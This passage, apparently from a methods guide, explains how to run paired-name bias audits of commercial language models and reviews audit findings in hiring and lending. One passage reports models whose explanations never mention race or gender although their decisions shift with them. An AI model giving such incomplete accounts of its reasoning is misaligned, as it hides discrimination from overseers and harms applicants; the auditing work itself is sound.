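|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82.5% | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| White | 92.4% | 87.3% | 67.9% |

An auditor should therefore use full names. Even with a matching surname, perceptions of first names varied widely. More than 95% of respondents perceived DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but for 20 of the 80 Black first names, fewer than 75% did.

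Several databases can help auditors choose names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* gives the racial make-up of 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, taken from voter files in six Southern states. *Validated Names Selection* has over 44,000 ratings of the race, citizenship, income and education that people associate with 600 names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. For audits in Europe, Ghekiere, Martiniello and colleagues (2025) tested how people perceive names in several countries, in *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin*.

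First names and surnames also have to fit together. A Korean first name with a Vietnamese surname, for example, would be unusual. Gaebler and colleagues avoided such combinations by drawing whole names from North Carolina's voter file. They trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from 100,000 of these names and kept the 20 strongest examples for each combination of race and gender. To test gender alone, an auditor can keep the surname fixed within a racial group, as Morla and colleagues did where possible. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) does the same with 40 first names per group.

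Using many names matters because each name has its own effect. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports tests in which language models chose investment amounts for people with 36 different names. In 13 of 16 runs, leaving out a single name could reverse the direction of a difference between groups of different origin. The differences that reversed were all small, at most 0.10 standard deviations, but many audits find small differences.

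Sending the same few names more often doesn't solve this. Suppose names within a group differ in their true average scores with a standard deviation of τ, and repeated scores for one name vary with a standard deviation of σ. If each group has m names and each name gets n scores, the standard error of the gap between two groups is:

√(2 × (τ²/m + σ²/(mn)))

Suppose τ = 2 points and σ = 10 points. With 4 names per group and 1,000 scores per name, the standard error is 1.43 points. With 40 names per group and 100 scores per name, it falls to 0.50 points for the same number of queries. More repetitions per name shrink only the second term, so 20 to 40 names per group is a sensible target. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 per group and found that individual names had only small effects and barely changed their estimates.

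### Class, age and birthplace

Names can signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from names, but later surveys show that people do so when asked. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected perceptions of 1,000 full names from 11,530 respondents. People associated white and Asian names with the most education and income, followed by Black names and then Hispanic names. Stating the person's education made the differences smaller. When both people had an Ivy League degree, the difference between Black and white names was much smaller, but respondents still placed Black names in a lower class. Giving both résumés the same education section therefore only partly controls for perceived class.

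Choosing names that suggest a higher class weakens the racial signal. In New York birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did the same share of those named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. Gaddis found that respondents recognized names typically given by the least educated Black mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for names typically given by the most educated. An auditor who picks only the most recognizable names will therefore also pick the ones that most suggest poverty. To avoid choosing between class and recognizability, an auditor can include both lower-class and higher-class names and report the gap for each group separately.

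Names matched on how people perceive them may still differ in what a model associates with them. Armstrong and colleagues selected 32 names from a tested list so that people would be about equally likely to perceive each as working or middle class, and unlikely to perceive any as an immigrant's. When they asked GPT-3.5 to write résumés for these names, the résumés for Asian and Hispanic names still contained signs of immigration, such as foreign degrees and non-native English.

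Auditors should therefore put the same questions to people and to the model. Morla and colleagues had ten volunteers and four models rate their 30 names. The volunteers perceived Black names as lower-status in 56% of ratings, but never perceived white names that way. The models' rates for Black names ranged from zero to 93%. The volunteers also perceived Hispanic names as foreign-born 95% of the time, so the researchers don't interpret any gap for Hispanic names as an effect of race.

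Age is easy to overlook when pairing names. Dorothy and Keisha, for example, were popular in different decades. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Gender influenced the 300,000 responses most, followed by age, then the name's popularity, then race. Paired names should therefore have similar typical birth years and similar popularity. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), which tested older models, identifies the number of tokens in a name as another possible influence. Rare names usually split into more tokens.

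None of these associations proves that the model uses it in a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that linking a surname to an elite university shows only an association. The auditor still has to test whether the surname changes the score.

### The manipulation check

For a manipulation check, the auditor sends the finished documents again and asks only for the applicant's race and gender. These requests are separate from the evaluation because asking both in the same request could change the score. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap can't tell whether the model detected the applicant's race without using it or failed to detect it.

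A model that infers the attribute only some of the time will show a smaller gap. Suppose a model scores an applicant 4 points lower when it infers that the applicant is Black, and the name has no other effect. If it infers this for 75% of the Black-named applicants and none of the white-named ones, the measured gap will be 3 points.

When given full names and asked directly, a model should identify the intended race at least 90% of the time. Gaebler and colleagues found rates above 90% in most cases, which they consider comparable to how well people infer race from names. Most of the failures came from weaker models that refused or gave unusable answers. In a test by Morla and colleagues, all four models identified the intended race every time.

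Agreement is much lower when the model has only a first name and may answer "Unknown". *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lists of Black first names from three sources. Depending on the list, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, and a version of Llama 3.1 did so in 4.7% to 11.2%. When the prompt stated the user's race, both models were right more than 99% of the time. A high score on a direct question therefore shows that the model can infer race from a name, but not that it does so while scoring a résumé. An auditor should ask both ways and report both rates.

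A model can fail the check and still treat the inputs differently. OLMo 2, an open-source model, never classified users as Black when they wrote in African American English, but dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. So a poor result on the check makes a zero gap hard to interpret, but it doesn't invalidate a gap the auditor finds.

Auditors should run the check and replace any names that fail before they look at any scores. Dropping names afterwards would let them, even unintentionally, keep the ones that produce the gap they expect.

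### Faces and voices

No two real people match exactly. Their photographs differ in bone structure, age, expression, hair, clothing and lighting, and their recordings differ in pitch, pace, accent, microphone and usually the words spoken. Crabtree and colleagues warn that photographs and audio may combine even more signals than names do. Auditors of face and speech systems therefore use several substitutes for exact pairs.

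**Generated faces.** Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used a neural network to generate 10,200 faces, changing one attribute at a time, and combined them into 48,000 pairs. They collected 555,000 human annotations of the faces' attributes and of how similar the paired faces looked. The three research models they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. Because a generator learns from real photographs, changing race may also change hair, apparent age or expression, and the generator may draw some groups less realistically than others. The annotations can catch changes that people notice but not those that only a model would detect.

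**Edited photographs.** Editing a photograph keeps the person the same but changes only some of the features that signal race. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, 2018) altered skin tone in photographs to find out why face-analysis systems misclassified the gender of dark-skinned women so often. They concluded that skin tone was not the cause, and their evidence suggested that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks was. An auditor who had edited only skin tone would have found little difference and might have cleared a system that does much worse on real dark-skinned women.

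One way to match speech inputs is to have every speaker read the same script, as in the public Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same English paragraph. In *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022) ran recordings of more than 2,700 speakers from 171 countries through popular transcription services. Accuracy was related to how closely the speaker's birth country was aligned politically with the United States, even after they controlled for several linguistic factors. With a shared script, recordings can still differ in voice, reading skill and microphone. A script also leaves out the grammar and vocabulary of ordinary speech, which may be where a system fails.

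**Statistical matching.** For *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues selected 19.8 hours of audio from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers so that the groups were similar in age and gender. Five commercial systems made an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was equally large on a subset of identical phrases, so word choice doesn't explain it. But different research projects recorded the Black speakers in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. Matching on age and gender can't remove differences in region or recording conditions.

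### Can race be varied alone?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). A paired test assumes that race is separate from everything else about a person, as a drug is separate from the patient who takes it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that it isn't, because race is a social category made up partly of the associations and unequal positions attached to it. Removing them leaves something other than race as people experience it. A researcher therefore needs a theory of what race is and which treatment is wrong before deciding what to hold fixed, and an experiment can't supply that theory.

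Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* Researchers often draw diagrams in which sex causes other traits, such as choice of university department. In doing so, they assume that they could change either sex or one of these traits without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of these traits partly constitute sex as a social category and are not effects of it.

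A résumé that says "captain, women's rugby team" has no obvious male counterpart. The auditor can write "men's rugby team" in the male version, write "rugby team" in both, or delete the line. Each choice may produce a different gap between the API's outputs for the two résumés, and the data don't show which pair differs only in the applicant's sex.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offer a way to keep the experiment. They treat race as a bundle of components, such as skin color, dialect, neighborhood and name. A researcher can't assign the whole bundle to someone, but can vary one component or expose a decision-maker to one cue. In a paired test, the name is the treatment and the model is the subject. The auditor fully controls which name the model receives, so the name's effect is well defined whatever race is. Morla and colleagues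 take this position on their own benchmark, which they say varies a surface proxy for perceived demographics.

This reply supports the causal claim, but calling an effect of names racial discrimination still needs an argument, particularly when names also signal class. Crabtree and colleagues describe two defensible views. If lower-class associations are part of how racial discrimination works, removing them from the test would hide some of the discrimination. If the researcher wants to measure the effect of race apart from class, the names should suggest the same class, but this requires assuming that perceived race doesn't itself cause perceived class. Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies most strongly to the second view.

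The claims an auditor might make therefore need different support:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Putting these Black names on these résumés lowered the score by 2 points. | Names assigned at random, and enough outputs |
| The model gives lower scores to applicants with distinctively Black names. | Many names per group, and a gap that doesn't depend on one or two of them |
| The model penalizes race and not class. | Names that the model associates with the same class, plus the assumption that race and class are separable |
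| The model disadvantages Black applicants. | Several kinds of cue, in the proportions in which real applicants show them |

The first two claims still hold despite the objection. The fourth goes well beyond what a name test can show. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 received a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Other cues can also give the opposite result. Tonneau and colleagues signaled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clear racial differences in opposite directions. The researchers recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each one separately.

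### When to reject a pair

An auditor should reject a pair, or replace its names, if any of these applies:

- The two copies differ anywhere outside the placeholders, including in spacing or punctuation.
- A leftover pronoun, title, family detail or club membership contradicts the new name.
- The new college or location conflicts with the dates or places of earlier jobs.
- The first name and surname rarely occur together.
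- The full name belongs to someone famous. The list that Armstrong and colleagues used includes Jermaine Jackson, which is also the name of a member of the Jackson 5.
- The model identifies the intended group less than 90% of the time when asked directly about the full name.
- The names differ clearly in suggested age, birthplace or popularity, or in suggested class if the auditor wants to separate race from class.
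- In a pair of images or recordings, human raters notice a change other than the intended one, or the quality differs.

If the auditor rejects one copy, they should also reject the other, since keeping it would leave the groups with different documents. The published method should state the rejection rules and how many pairs each rule removed.

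## Sending the queries and computing the gap

Once the names pass the manipulation check, the auditor can send the pairs to the model and compute the gap. Suppose for now that the vendor doesn't update the system during the audit. The result can then be wrong only by chance or because the auditor treats the two members of a pair differently.

### Sending each pair

The same procedure works for every pair:

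1. Pick the next pair at random from the whole list, so that the auditor doesn't test one group or prompt on Monday and another on Tuesday.
2. Choose at random which member goes first.
3. Send the two members seconds apart, each in a new conversation that contains only the instructions and one document.
4. Use the same account, region, speed tier and settings for both.
5. Save the complete response before extracting a score or decision from it.

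Interleaving means sending both members of a pair close together, in random order. The same version of the system will then probably process both, which limits the bias an update can cause. Interleaving is useful even without updates, because conditions on the vendor's servers change through the day. Vendors often charge less for large batches of requests, half price in Anthropic's case, but then the vendor, not the auditor, decides when each request runs.

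Each résumé must go in a separate conversation because a model that has read one may judge the next by comparison. If it sees the same résumé under two names, it may also recognize the test. An API normally treats each request independently, unless the customer's program resends earlier messages or uses a feature that carries information over. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists one such feature, persisted reasoning. An auditor should leave it off.

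The auditor should also specify every setting explicitly, since defaults change between models. Anthropic's models, for example, have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason before answering. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default is now medium, but it was high on Claude Opus 5. An auditor who compared the two models without setting the effort would also be comparing two effort levels.

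### Why identical requests give different outputs

Auditors have often set the temperature to zero to try to get the same answer every time, but several current models no longer allow this. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature except the default, and that zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. OpenAI accepts a temperature and returns log probabilities only when the customer sets reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, so an auditor has to estimate their chance of answering "yes" by sending the same input repeatedly.

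Even where a vendor allows a temperature of zero, outputs still vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a program may compute (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the order depends on the batch's size. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a customer can't control how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

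The company sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, a version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which may discourage vendors from using it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls how the software picks tokens, not how it rounds numbers.

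Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In one example, a model assigned a probability of 49.8% to "know" as the next word and 43.9% to "have". In another configuration, the two probabilities were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other, and "have" ranked first. Reasoning models were less stable because they write long texts, in which an early difference can grow. The researchers recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running the test several times and reporting error bars.

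Rounding has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). It therefore mostly affects borderline résumés. With interleaving, the randomness from rounding makes the estimated gap less precise but doesn't favor either name.

Even if setting the temperature to zero made answers perfectly repeatable, it could hide or exaggerate a gap. Suppose a model would answer "yes" 80% of the time for a white name and 60% of the time for a Black name. At temperature zero it answers "yes" to both, and the 20-point gap disappears. If the chances were 51% and 49%, it would always answer "yes" for the white name and "no" for the Black name, turning a 2-point gap into a 100-point one. The auditor should use the temperature customers use, which on many current models is the only one available.

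How often to repeat each input depends on how many résumés the auditor has. Let d be the standard deviation of the true score gap from one résumé to another, and let s be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same input. With N résumés and k scores for each member of a pair, the standard error of the average gap is:

√(d²/N + 2s²/(Nk))

For a fixed total of 2Nk queries, only the first term changes, and it shrinks as N grows, so adding résumés helps more than repeating them, as with names. Repetition makes sense when résumés are scarce, and an auditor should repeat at least a small subset, perhaps 50 résumés 20 times each, to measure the randomness.

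### Refusals and unreadable answers

Sometimes a model refuses to evaluate an applicant or returns text that contains no usable rating. When a Claude model declines a request, Anthropic returns the code for a successful request and gives "refusal" as the reason the output stopped, so a program that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal. Anthropic also offers a fallback that sends refused requests to another model. The auditor should turn this off, since otherwise different models may answer the two members of a pair.

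Names can influence whether a model gives a usable answer. In the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, the rate of unusable answers was below 2% for ten of the eleven models but 25.7% for Mixtral 8x7B. Compared with white applicants, Mixtral's rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants and 1.5 points higher for Black applicants. Dropping those answers would have left different applications in each group. Auditors should therefore report the rate of unusable answers for each group.

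Auditors should decide in advance how to treat failures. If a network fault prevents a response, they can resend both queries in the pair. Resending a refused query until the model answers would hide the refusals that customers experience. If a customer's software would pass over an applicant whom the model refused to rate, auditors should count the refusal as a rejection.

If it is unclear how to count unusable answers, the auditor can calculate the gap twice, first counting them all as rejections and then all as passes. Suppose an auditor sends 1,030 pairs and gets two usable answers for 1,000 of them, with a gap of 2.5 points in favor of white names. In the other 30 pairs, only the résumé with the Black name got an unusable answer, and the résumé with the white name passed in 15. The gap across all 1,030 pairs is 3.9 points if the unusable answers count as rejections and 1.0 point if they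 count as passes. White names have the advantage in both cases, but its size is uncertain.

To extract ratings from free text, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini convert the other models' responses into a standard format. They checked 100 conversions by hand and found no errors. An auditor who uses a model this way should remove the names first, so that they can't influence the conversion. The auditor should also record the converting model's version, because its vendor can update it too.

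### What to log

For each call, the auditor should keep:

- the pair, the member and which member went first
- the times of the request and the response
- the model name requested, the model name returned and any other version identifier in the response
- every setting, including those left at their defaults
- the exact input
- the raw output and the reason it stopped
- the extracted score or decision, and the version of the program that extracted it

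The auditor should log the raw output and time of each query. If the extraction contains a mistake, the auditor can correct it from the raw output without querying the model again, which may not be possible if the vendor has withdrawn the model. The auditor can use the times to separate pairs sent before an update from pairs sent after it. The log should also include any check prompts, the fixed inputs that auditors resend to see whether the system has changed.

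### The gap in 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of résumés to a model that answers only "pass" or "fail". Version A of each résumé has a white name and version B a Black name. The results are:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 460 | 60 | 520 |
| **A fails** | 35 | 445 | 480 |
| **Total** | 495 | 505 | 1,000 |

Version A passes 52.0% of the time and version B 49.5%, so the gap is 2.5 percentage points. Of the 1,000 pairs, 905 receive matching decisions and contribute nothing to the gap. In the other 95, called discordant pairs, only version A passes in 60 and only version B in 35, which gives (60 − 35) / 1,000 = 2.5%.

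McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance among the discordant pairs. If names had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor A or B, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of pairs in which only A passes and c the number in which only B passes. The test statistic is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 35) / √95 ≈ 2.6

A value this far from zero would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If there are fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Here the exact probability is 1.4%. The standard error of the gap is 0.97 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 4.4 points.

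Now suppose the auditor ignored the pairing and compared 520 passes out of 1,000 with 495 out of 1,000, as if the two groups had sent unrelated résumés. The pass rate across both groups is 50.75%, so the calculation is:

z = 0.025 / √(0.5075 × 0.4925 × 2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.1

The standard error is now 2.24 points. Chance would produce a gap as large as 2.5 points about a quarter of the time, so the same gap would no longer count as evidence of discrimination.

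The unpaired calculation is less precise because it allows for one group getting better résumés by chance. In a paired test this can't happen, because both names go on the same résumés. Most résumés are strong enough to pass or weak enough to fail under either name, so most of the variation in quality cancels out within pairs. If the two decisions in each pair were unrelated, about 500 of the 1,000 pairs would be discordant instead of 95. Putting 500 into McNemar's formula, with the same difference of 25, gives 1.1 again.

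To match the precision of the 1,000 pairs, an unpaired audit would need about 5,260 résumés per group, or 10,520 queries instead of 2,000. At Claude Opus 5.5's standard prices, with 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens per query, the paired audit would cost about $32 and the unpaired one about $168. The time saved may matter more than the money, because the vendor is less likely to update the model during a shorter audit.

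### How many pairs to send

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect and on the share of pairs that will be discordant. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number is approximately:

7.85 × (discordant share) / (gap)²

The table gives rounded results.

| Share of pairs that are discordant | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap | For a 2.5-point gap | For a 1-point gap |
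|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 300 | 1,190 | 7,450 |
| 20% | 630 | 2,510 | 15,700 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 6,280 | 39,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. If the true gap and discordant share matched those in the example, 1,000 pairs would have had only about a 73% chance of producing a significant result.

Auditors rarely know the discordant share beforehand, but through an API they can estimate it cheaply with a pilot of 100 or 200 pairs. They should then fix the number of pairs before starting the main audit. Anyone who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they are significant will report false gaps more than 5% of the time, unless they use a test designed for continuous monitoring.

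For scores, the formula uses the variance of the within-pair difference instead of the discordant share. Gaebler and colleagues expected to be able to detect differences of 0.1 points on their 1-to-5 scale. If repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the name shifts every résumé's score by the same amount, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.5², or 0.5, and the auditor needs about 390 pairs.

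### When matching adds little

Matching is not always the better design. Mike Vuolo, Christopher Uggen and Sarah Lageson discuss the choice in *To Match or Not to Match?*, a chapter in the volume on audit studies that Gaddis edited. In his introduction, Gaddis explains that pairing can have statistical advantages, but that sending each employer only one application arouses less suspicion. An employer with few applicants may also compare the two paired applicants directly, so that one's success reduces the other's chances.

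The statistical advantage of pairing shrinks as the share of discordant pairs rises. Pairing removes variation between résumés, so it can't help if there is little such variation. If the model recommends every résumé 60% of the time at random, a paired test will be no more precise than an unpaired one. The same happens if the model's randomness is much greater than the differences in résumé quality.

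An auditor using an API should usually use matched pairs, because copying a résumé is easy and a model that processes each request separately can't compare the two versions. Close pairs of photographs or recordings are harder to find. If an auditor has 5,000 usable recordings but can match only 400 of them well, an unmatched comparison that adjusts for age, region and recording quality may be more precise, but differences the auditor didn't measure are more likely to bias it.

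Asking the model to choose between the two members of a pair makes every pair discordant. Detecting a 2.5-point difference in how often the model chooses each name would then take about 12,600 pairs. But a forced choice may exaggerate the name's influence, because nothing else distinguishes the two members.

### Pairs that share a résumé or a name

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 pairs as independent. Suppose instead that the auditor had only 100 résumés and used each with ten pairs of names. If something in one résumé makes the model more sensitive to names, all ten of its pairs will tend to show a gap. The audit then provides less information than one with 1,000 separate résumés.

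With m pairs per résumé and a correlation of ρ between the differences in pairs that share a résumé, the variance of the average gap increases by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten pairs per résumé and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The z value in the example falls from 2.6 to 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval widens to between −0.1 and 5.1 points, so the gap is no longer significant at the 5% level.

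A simple solution is to average the ten differences for each résumé and analyze the 100 averages. Alternatively, the auditor can calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each résumé. Gaebler and colleagues clustered theirs by the real application behind each test document. Repeated draws of the same pair also belong in one cluster, because sending 100 pairs ten times each doesn't produce 1,000 independent pairs.

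Pairs that share a name are also related. If the audit uses 20 names per group, each name appears in about 50 of the 1,000 pairs, and an unusual name affects all of those pairs. The auditor can cluster by name as well as by résumé, or fit a model with a separate random effect for each name, as Gaebler and colleagues did in a second analysis. Accounting for shared names matters if the conclusion is about Black names in general. If the conclusion is only about these 20 names, the names are fixed and clustering by résumé is enough.

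Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 30 clusters, which here are résumés. With so few, the auditor can use a permutation test. A program picks about half of the résumés at random, swaps the A and B labels on all their pairs, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, with a new random selection each time. The share of these artificial gaps that are at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

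### Testing many groups and prompts

An auditor who compares three racial groups with white applicants, and women with men, under five prompts will run 20 tests. Even if names have no effect on the model's output, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% here. The 2.5-point gap in the example has a p-value of about 1%, so it would fail. With this correction, an audit needs about 1.9 times as many pairs to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. A less strict option is to control the expected share of false positives among the reported gaps, as Kline and colleagues did when they identified 23 companies. This option suits a search through many models or groups for cases to investigate further. An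 auditor who plans to accuse one named vendor should choose one main comparison before collecting data and label the others exploratory.

An auditor who wants to know how the model treats names in general can assign several prompt wordings at random, using the same wording for both members of a pair, and estimate one average gap instead of testing each wording separately. Gaebler and colleagues produced four alternative wordings by having GPT-4 translate their prompt into another language and back. They also changed the task, for example by leaving out the interview transcripts, naming a mostly white school district in West Virginia, or adding an instruction to follow federal guidance on discrimination. GPT-3.5's race and gender gaps changed only modestly, often by no more than chance would explain. Another model might be more sensitive to wording, so the auditor should still report the gap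 for each wording alongside the average.

### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model treats names equally. Suppose an auditor sends only 100 pairs, and only A passes in 6 of them and only B in 4. The 2-point gap is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2 points, so the data are consistent with both no discrimination and a large penalty for Black names.

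To claim that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter, such as 5 points, and tests both the hypothesis that the true gap is at least 5 points in A's favor and the hypothesis that it is at least 5 points in B's favor. If the auditor can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the gap is smaller than 5 points either way. The auditor can run both tests at once by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

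For the 1,000 independent pairs, the 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points, so the auditor can say that the model favors white names and that the gap is smaller than 5 points. If the limit were 2 points instead of 5, the auditor could make only the first claim. The 100-pair audit supports neither claim, since its 90% interval extends to 7.2 points.

A tighter limit requires more pairs. If the true gap is zero and 9.5% of pairs are discordant, an auditor needs about 8,100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 1 percentage point. The limit must be based on the harm a gap would cause, because a vendor that chose its limit after seeing the interval could make almost any gap look negligible.

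## What paired tests of commercial models have found

Recent paired hiring audits of commercial language models have found small advantages for women and Black applicants more often than penalties, but the same model can favor a group in one audit and penalize it in another.

### Audits before language models

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) traces audits of commercial language software back to 2013, when Latanya Sweeney searched Google for names held mostly by Black or mostly by white people. Searches for the mostly Black names were much more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

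Google's Jigsaw unit later launched Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. Journalists and ordinary users sent it sentences that differed only in the identity mentioned. Early versions gave "I am a black woman" a much higher toxicity score than "I am a white man". Larger audits confirmed the pattern and found bias against people with disabilities. Researchers ran similar tests on sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative. Koenecke and colleagues tested speech services by comparing matched groups of speakers instead of exact pairs.

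### 801 teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues started with 1,373 real applications to a large public school district in Texas. They kept the 801 applicants who had submitted a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. Of these, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic.

The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), for a total of 6,408. They gave the model a job description, the résumé and the interview transcript. The model first wrote a paragraph on the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then rated professionalism, experience, fit and, finally, whether the district should hire the candidate, all on a scale of 1 to 5. The main analysis used only the final rating. The researchers asked for the rest because models tend to give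 better answers after writing out their reasons.

The 2024 preprint covers eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both versions, the models rated women somewhat higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat higher than white candidates with the same application. Mistral's models had smaller racial gaps than the others.

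Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the gaps come from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior, partly to correct biases. They did not test this. If they are right, a vendor could change the gaps whenever it repeats post-training for a new version.

The researchers also hid names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender in the original applications, but GPT-3.5's adverse impact ratios changed little. By contrast, the Manhattan Institute (2026) reports that David Rozado found much smaller disparities, or none, after removing cues such as explicit gender and ethnicity fields. The two results need not conflict, because an adverse impact ratio also reflects other differences between real applicants.

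### Women ahead, Black men behind

An audit that tests race and gender separately can miss a penalty that applies only to Black men. Jiafu An and colleagues report such a penalty in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). They built about 361,000 résumés and had five models score them from 0 to 100. They assigned experience, education and skills at random instead of matching them within pairs, so the groups were equally qualified only on average.

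GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men with the same qualifications, white women 0.22 points more, and Black men 0.30 points less. With equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates averaged only 0.07 points below white candidates, so a test of race alone would have found almost no difference.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can change who passes because many résumés score close to any given cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of résumés would pass, the differences raised the pass rate by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lowered it by 1.4 for Black men. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. The pattern held in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

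Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score résumés. Lukk (2026) classifies their result as favoring advantaged groups in *FairFund-Bench*. Armstrong and colleagues used only ten base résumés, so their scores are weaker evidence of how the model generally behaves than those from the two larger audits.

Outside hiring, Donald Bowen and colleagues audited mortgage decisions. They took real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical applicants.

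### Adding a real company to the prompt

Some gaps appear only when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With these simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero.

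The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

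The gap for the three commercial models disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned with an added instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. An auditor therefore can't rule out a gap by reading a model's explanations.

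Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. Either the rule or the change of model could explain the difference in Claude's results between conditions.

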